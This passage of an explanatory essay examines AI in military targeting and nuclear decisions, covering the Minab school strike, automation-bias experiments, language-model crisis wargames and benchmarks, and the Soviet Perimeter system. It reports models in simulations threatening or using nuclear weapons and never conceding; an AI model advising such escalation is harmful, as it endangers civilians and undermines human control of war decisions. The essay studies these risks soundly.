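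The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. Planners fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

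The officials described several missed chances to catch the mistake. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who assess risks to civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school, and the officials could not say whether a review would have been enough to catch the mistake.

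Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

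The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release it until after the November elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the government had still not given a cause for the strike.

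No public evidence shows whether Claude ranked the school, how highly Maven rated it, or whether anyone looked at a recent photograph before approving the strike. It is also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school, since the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years without time pressure. Most likely, people made the original error, and faster planning and fewer reviewers removed some of the last chances to notice it.

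Iran has no nuclear weapons, so this mistake could not have started a nuclear war. A similar mistake in a war with China or Russia could put a shared command post or a nuclear missile unit on the target list, mislabeled as an ordinary conventional site. If one entry in 500 were wrong in this way, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 26 such errors. Each would result in the kind of attack Acton worries about, and the attacker might not know it.

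### When both sides' machines react to each other

People still approved the strikes in Iran. A different danger arises if opposing automated systems respond to each other directly, which writers often compare to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

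According to the regulators' report, summarised by CNNMoney (2010), the trouble began when a large investor used an automated program to sell futures contracts (bets on the future level of the market). High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, often to one another. The investor's program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price, so as the others traded faster, it sold faster, and prices fell further.

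Every program could work as its designers intended and still contribute to such a crash. The regulators concluded that interactions between these programs "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets" (quoted in WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

Two military systems could get into a similar loop. Suppose each answers the other's last action with one g times as strong. After n responses, the strength of the action is:

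strength = starting strength × gⁿ

If each response is 0.8 times as strong as the action before it (g = 0.8), the exchange soon dies out. If g is 1.2, the thirtieth response is about 237 times as strong as the first action. Reaching that point takes 30 hours if responses come an hour apart, which gives commanders many chances to stop the exchange, but only five minutes if they come ten seconds apart. Speed can therefore prevent anyone from stopping the exchange in time, even though it doesn't make the exchange grow.

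Some of the differences between war and the stock market make war look more dangerous. In 2010 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds and prices then steadied. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. No authority can pause two armies at once, so each side would have to stop while fearing that the other would carry on, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. Trading firms can also test their programs on records of real markets, but a military can't test its software against an enemy's secret system.

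Other differences make a "flash war" less likely. Ships, aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, however quickly a computer gives the order, and each side has a limited supply of them. Commanders can also choose which actions to automate. Unlike a trading program, which exists to trade, a military system can report an attack and leave the response to a person. Nuclear-armed states that keep a human in the loop for nuclear use would still have a break between a conventional exchange and a nuclear one.

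Such a loop is most plausible in cyber operations, where attack and response can both happen in seconds. A cyber clash could then spread to other forces. If an automated defence struck back at a network that also carried nuclear warnings, the other side might take this as preparation for a first strike. Its leaders would have to work out what had happened after the automated exchange was already over. No two military systems are known to have escalated against each other in this way, so the argument rests on theory and on the market analogy.

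### The fear of losing quickly

Fast weapons could also make a crisis more dangerous even when they work as intended. The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes this argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. He examines how they could affect deterrence, arms races and wartime escalation. He also discussed these topics in a talk for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published as *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

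A war fought at machine speed may be won or lost faster. A government that expects this has less confidence that it could recover from a bad start, so waiting in a crisis looks more dangerous. Once fighting begins, a losing government may feel that it has to escalate while it still can. A government that doubts its commanders could keep up may also hand more decisions to machines in advance.

A fast conventional war might leave little time for diplomacy. A state that loses 5% of its remaining air defences each day has lost about 40% after ten days. At 5% each hour, it loses as much in ten hours, but diplomats would need about as long to arrange a ceasefire as in the slower war.

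In a discussion reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that conventional uses of autonomy could pose a "large risk" to crisis stability. He added that leaders who doubt their second-strike capability are more likely to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces. This suggests that the fear of losing quickly would be strongest in states with small or vulnerable arsenals.

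The Iran campaign offers some support for his argument. American planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the opening attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The leaders of a nuclear-armed state under such an attack might well think they had hours to use their weapons or lose them.

But Iran did respond. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, an Army report describes Iran's attacks in the war's opening hours as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. The fast opening did not paralyze Iran as planners wanted, even though Iran was a much weaker opponent. This is a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons would quickly decide a war between major powers. That doubt would reduce the danger Horowitz describes only if leaders shared it during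 a crisis.

### The military case for speed

Human decisions are too slow for some kinds of defence. A missile that appears over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in about 33 seconds at 900 metres per second. In that time the crew has to detect it, identify it and fire, and may need a second shot. Since the Cold War, navies have therefore used close-range guns that can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically.

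Large drone attacks create a similar problem. If 50 drones arrive within five minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to decide on each, the operator can deal with only 15. More operators would help, but they would have to coordinate to avoid firing at the same drone while others got through. Software can divide up the targets almost instantly.

The Iranian attacks show both the value and the limits of such defences. The Army report says that American and allied forces intercepted most of them, but it does not establish how much automation contributed. On 1 March, a drone that no radar had detected hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Loudspeakers had announced an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A faster reaction could not have stopped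 an undetected drone, but better sensors or a stronger roof might have saved lives.

Automatic defences can also kill the wrong people. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Still, shooting down an incoming missile or drone is much less likely to start an escalating exchange than striking the base that launched it, because interception does no damage on the opponent's territory. Interception therefore tends to keep g low in the formula above.

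A quick conventional defence could also reduce the need for nuclear threats. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first partly because it feared it could not stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. A state that can halt an invasion in its first days has less reason to make such threats, and an attacker that expects to fail may not start the war.

This benefit depends on how the defender stops the attack. Destroying tanks at the border or missiles in flight protects the defender without threatening the attacker's nuclear forces. Rapid strikes on radars, missile bases and command posts deep inside the attacker's territory might win the war sooner, but many of those targets are likely to be entangled with nuclear forces.

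## How do people and AI models decide about escalation under time pressure?

American officers say that people approved the strikes on Iran, and most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. How much protection this gives depends on how people use a machine's advice when they have little time to check it, and on what the machine tends to advise. Researchers have tested both, but never with real leaders in a real crisis.

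### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by firing at an aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as hostile. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Stanislav Petrov's distrust of his satellites in 1983 turned out to be right, but if real missiles had been in the air, it would have been algorithm aversion.

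Researchers disagree about whether the most famous example of automation bias is one. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and fire control, wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

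The US Navy's investigation supports the second account on the main point. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kania also blames the complexity of the display, which could be part of the explanation under either account, since correct data doesn't help a crew that can't find or read it in time.

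The Patriot shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are better evidence of automation bias. Patriot can identify and engage targets automatically, but a person can override it. It shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 launches, according to Breaking Defense. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of failures that began with the automated tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The Army usually relied on the automated settings, which then made a person less likely to stop the mistake.

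John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that such a system, when operated by a badly trained crew, is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew could override the machine but lacked the skill and habit of doing so. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, finds that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation. If so, telling individual operators to be more sceptical won't do much to reduce that bias.

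### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Accidents show that these mistakes happen but not how often, since nobody writes a report when a crew handles the computer's advice well. Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of either ten or seven seconds.

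In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the source was well tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. Overall, participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

In the AI rounds, people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with about 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

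These percentages include people who rightly changed a wrong answer, so they are not error rates. The fall to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected bad advice, that they also rejected good advice, or that they needed advice less. The results at the high end of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed both in time and in how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

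Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9%). Because only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it when it was given was higher, at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

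The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The amount of testing made little difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrusted the machine far more often than they overtrusted it. This conclusion is doubtful because the calculation appears to count anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as rejecting it, including people whose first answer was already right.

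The sample size supports the same conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. About 258 of those would have contained correct advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections. Cadets who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. Most of them probably agreed with it and had nothing to change.

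The result on wrong advice is more secure and is encouraging for military training, but the experiment doesn't show that training caused it. The cadets were better at the task than the public, who identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. A clear difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but the adjustment can't remove every difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small course bonus, and officers who have worked with a system for years may behave differently.

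Nobody in either experiment had time to get used to a reliable machine. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better missile-warning software would give operators a consistently accurate system.

### Human players with fast machines

Deciding whether to escalate is harder than identifying an aircraft, because the right choice depends on what an opponent will do next. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RAND wargame on this problem. Human players managed a fictional conventional conflict in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

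The game was exploratory, and one game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios, but their explanation is still useful. Deterrence used to require people to understand other people. Now they must also predict the other side's machines, and those machines must interpret human signals. A commander who holds fire to signal restraint achieves nothing if the opposing software cannot recognise the signal.

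CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a different result from a later set of games, crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in early 2023. Players faced a rival whose level of AI was uncertain. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military measures whatever the rival's AI could do.

The two results are compatible. In the RAND game, fast machines took part in the fighting, while CSIS tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changed how people handled a crisis. People may plan much as they did before and still lose control of events once the machines are acting. The CSIS games may also have been too few to detect a modest effect.

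### The first wargames with language models

In 2024, researchers began using language models as players in crisis simulations. They describe a crisis to a model, give it the role of a leader and a list of possible actions, and record what it chooses. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models. All five escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour.

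That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game offered no nuclear options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the result cautiously, saying that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

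### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer simulation with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

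In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline set by the scenario.

The table counts each side of a game separately, so a model that played itself appears twice. The last two columns leave out those games.

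| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. According to the table, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games (17%) and in all eight of its appearances in deadline games. If it were equally likely to use them in both kinds of game, and the appearances were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000.

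Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the cause. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline games involved issues like fear of a first strike or the survival of the regime, while the open-ended games were mostly about alliances and shifting power. A leader who fears a first strike has a reason to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, but thinks deadlines are the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario both ways would be a much stronger test.

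The "deadline" in this simulation was a known final turn, and the models had no less time to think. A player who is losing on the last turn has no future to protect. This resembles the position of a leader who believes that a chance to act is about to disappear, which is a real danger in a crisis. The simulation provides no evidence on the separate problem of having only seven minutes to absorb a briefing.

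Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were at least partly accidental. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more extreme one to represent technical failures or unauthorised acts. This rule turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign, which was already far from restrained. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

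### Why no model conceded anything

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give way, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

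The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore gave territory to the opponent and could bring nothing in return, because the game had no negotiated settlement. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so one side could win with a nuclear attack. A human player who wanted to win under these rules might also never concede.

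The models' forecasts may be more relevant to military use than their choices. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

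Software that predicts an opponent from past behaviour could fail in the same way in a real crisis, because most of the opponent's record comes from times when it had less at stake. Payne points out that human analysts make this mistake too. The games do not show whether the models are more or less prone to it than people.

Critics doubt that we can learn much from such games about nuclear war between human leaders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) finds Payne's work interesting as a study of the models and useful to the companies that train them, but of little help in understanding a conflict that people control. This criticism seems right about the rate of nuclear use. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but that figure is not a forecast of what human leaders would do.

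### The same question, asked five times

Long games also make it hard to tell why a model chose as it did, because each move depends on all the earlier ones. *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment on how AI judges military interventions, argues for short, controlled questions for this reason. Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used such questions on a large scale and published the results in August 2026.

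Specialists in international relations wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the others cover arms control, efforts to stop another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

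The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of escalation answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the state in question, averaging 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that ignored this would be poor. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk, and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for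 GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

The models often answered the same escalation prompt differently across five runs. All five answers matched on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to a prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

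Some of this variation came from the settings. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness in the choice of words, and shuffled the order of the options each time. A military could reduce the randomness to get the same answer more often, but that would only hide the problem, because earlier work on crisis simulations found that rewording a question can also change the answer. In one nuclear study that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

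### Why the two studies look so different

Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Repetition explains some of the gap. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

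1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

That is far above 2% but still well below 95%. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the remaining gap. Payne's models played to win under rules that rewarded escalation, and his prompts described the leaders' personalities and sometimes warned that an opportunity might not return. The models in the benchmark gave a single recommendation and never saw an opponent respond.

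A model's tendency to escalate therefore depends on the role, the rules and the wording, as well as on the version of the model, so measuring it once in a laboratory is not enough. Developers have already replaced several of the models in these studies, and the newer ones may behave differently. Any test meant to support a purchase would have to use the complete system, with its real instructions and data, in the kind of task officers would give it.

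Neither study compares the models with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers, partly because experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed a great many of them. Nobody knows whether generals given the same scenarios would choose a nuclear threat less often than the models, which did so in 23% of answers.

The inconsistency is easier to apply to real advice because it matters whichever answer is right. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, two aides who ask it the same question have a 48% chance of getting different advice. A leader who sees both answers at least learns that the model's advice varies. With only one aide and a few minutes, the leader would see a single confident recommendation and have no reason to suspect that a second run might have produced a different one.

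### When a model has written the options

A language model would more plausibly advise a person on nuclear use than make the decision itself, and no government has announced that it wants a model to decide. The model might summarise the intelligence, propose three or four courses of action and predict how the opponent would respond to each, and a person would then choose. That person would have full authority over the choice but may have had no part in selecting the options.

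Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of how much the answer options matter when they repeated a sample of their prompts with an extra option, "None of the above". The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out by offering only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". The original results could not show this because every answer had to fit the list.

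When software draws up a list of options, a leader may not notice what is missing. If the list contains an air strike, a blockade and a nuclear threat, the leader may reject the threat and feel that human judgement has worked, even though the best choice may have been a private message to the other side, which wasn't on the list. Human staff leave things out too, and officers have long been suspected of offering presidents one acceptable option between two bad ones. A president can ask an adviser what they rejected and why. A model can also produce reasons, but they may not match what led to its answer.

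The experiments with aircraft pictures made it easier for people to use their own judgement than this arrangement would, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice and could compare the two. Someone who sees the machine's recommendation first may never form a separate view. Staff could likewise write down their own assessment before they open the model's, but that takes time, and they may well skip it when they are in a hurry.

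Reviewers also need independent information to catch the software's errors. If software makes 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers accept wrong advice 8% of the time, as the cadets did, four errors get through. But the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves. If reviewers rely on the same faulty database as the software, as seems to have happened before the Minab strike, nearly all 50 could get through, however alert the reviewers are.

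Repetition also makes people less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with obscure error messages. Operators pressed P to proceed so often, sometimes hundreds of times a day, that doing so stopped meaning anything to them. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator kept restarting it and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. An officer who approves hundreds of sound targeting recommendations could likewise start approving them without thinking.

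Nuclear decisions would be too rare to become routine, but the reports and forecasts that lead up to them would be frequent enough to. Strategic Command prepares the options for a full-scale missile attack in advance, so a model would have most influence in a crisis that lasts hours or days, when staff have to invent options and decide which are worth a leader's attention. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, and the naval blockade that Kennedy chose gained support only as they argued.

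## Would automatic retaliation make deterrence safer?

An automatic retaliation system launches nuclear weapons when it detects certain conditions, without a further human decision. Its supporters want to guard against an attack that kills the leader or cuts off contact before the leader can give an order. The system might deter such an attack, and a leader who trusted it would have less reason to launch early. It could also start a nuclear war by mistake. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system, but the best evidence suggests that it left the final step to people.

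### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains how it fitted into the wider command system.

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which connected the launch network but launched nothing. The General Staff, the top military headquarters, would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to retaliate only after this confirmation.

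The preliminary command also allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded, and then that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure reportedly helped with the first check, and dead communication lines with the second. If both conditions held, the post could fire command missiles, which transmit the launch order by radio directly to the silos while in flight.

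Little documentation exists on whether a person had to approve that last step, and former Soviet officials contradicted one another about it in the early 1990s. Varfolomey Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, said sensors could trigger a launch of all missiles even if every command centre was destroyed. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous.

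Soviet documents support Danilevich's account. According to Podvig, they show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though Podvig says outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had.

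Even less is known about the present system. According to an Interfax story in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised Perimeter, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

The operators may also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would never trust an automated engine-fire alert without other evidence. In simulations they trusted the alert alone, then told the experimenters that there had been other evidence. A crew in a bunker, with sensors reporting explosions and no communication with Moscow, would have even less evidence to check the system's warning against.

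### Certain retaliation and a patient leader

The first argument for automation is that it would make a strike on the leadership pointless. Suppose an attacker would lose 100 if its victim retaliated, but thinks that killing the victim's leaders has a 60% chance of preventing retaliation. Its expected loss from striking first is 40. If it would also lose 100 by being struck first, the threshold from Schelling's problem is 40%, and it would strike if it thought the chance of being attacked was higher than that. If automatic retaliation cut the chance of preventing retaliation from 60% to 5%, the threshold would rise to 95%.

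Automatic retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about the system. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States the principles of its nuclear command, including its protection against a decapitating attack.

The second argument is that automation would let a leader wait. Without a backup, a leader who receives an uncertain warning has to launch on it or risk dying before giving the order. With Perimeter, a Soviet leader could send the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything exploded. If the alarm was false, the lack of explosions would keep the system from launching. For this reason, Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, saw it as a safeguard against hasty decisions.

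This is a strong argument for Perimeter but a weak one for automation. The leader can wait because the system acts only after explosions and because somebody will be left to give the order. Officers in a protected bunker can wait for explosions and then give the order themselves, so the decision doesn't need to be automated.

Switching on such a system could also make a crisis worse. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Russian arsenal, warns that an opponent could read a declaration of high alert as a sign of willingness to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet idea of announcing the automatic mode would have carried this risk, but keeping the mode secret would have removed the deterrent effect.

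### A proposal for the United States

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to decide. They suggested that the president could choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

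They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the "inbound threat". That suggests it would act while the missiles were still in flight, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions. If so, the system would be an automated form of launch on warning, and any false alarm that fooled the software could start a war.

The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin presented AI as the fourth of four options, and said their main concern was not which one the country chose. The other three were to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains; to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent; and to place missiles close to an adversary's borders, so that it faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate.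 They conceded that AI can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned the board game Go, and that it might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons had not changed the threat as claimed. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary missile, which gives bombers more time to take off and the president more time to act. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can't reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades.

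He also doubted that the software would have reliable data, because an adversary would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and their communication links once it began. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but a nuclear command system might lose much of its information about the war. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, sealed letters like those Britain gives its submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. These would protect the president's ability to retaliate without handing the decision to software.

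*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its users fed it mostly information that fitted their fears, and the resulting bias contributed to the Soviet alert during the Able Archer exercise in 1983. People still decided how to act on VRYAN's estimates, but under the American proposal a similar error could lead directly to a launch.

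An automatic system would also be a target for hackers, who might try to trigger a launch or prevent one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which some groups of players could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those groups chose to launch a nuclear attack. A rival that knew of a weakness in an automatic system could therefore be more likely to attack.

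### Does Russia have a better reason?

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with nuclear specialists, includes the claim that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Podvig's history partly supports this. The Soviet Union had no radars far outside its territory that could detect American missiles early, and satellites added little time for a decision. Russia also has more reason to worry about its submarines, which are easier to detect than American ones.

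The same history shows why this is not a good reason to remove people from the decision. Soviet planners did not expect most of their missiles to survive an attack. One document assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Retaliation on that scale requires a few missiles to survive and an order to reach them, but it does not require launching within minutes. Perimeter could get the order through while leaving the final decision to officers.

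Perimeter has not removed the temptation to strike first either. In 2018 Yesin said that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe. He also said that year that Perimeter might become ineffective once the United States left the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles. He was retired and may have meant both remarks partly as warnings to Washington. But if he was right that Perimeter could fail, Russian leaders would have less reason to wait than its designers hoped.

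### Threats backed by a machine

A state could also use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway unless its programmers had programmed it not to. Schelling compared such commitments to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

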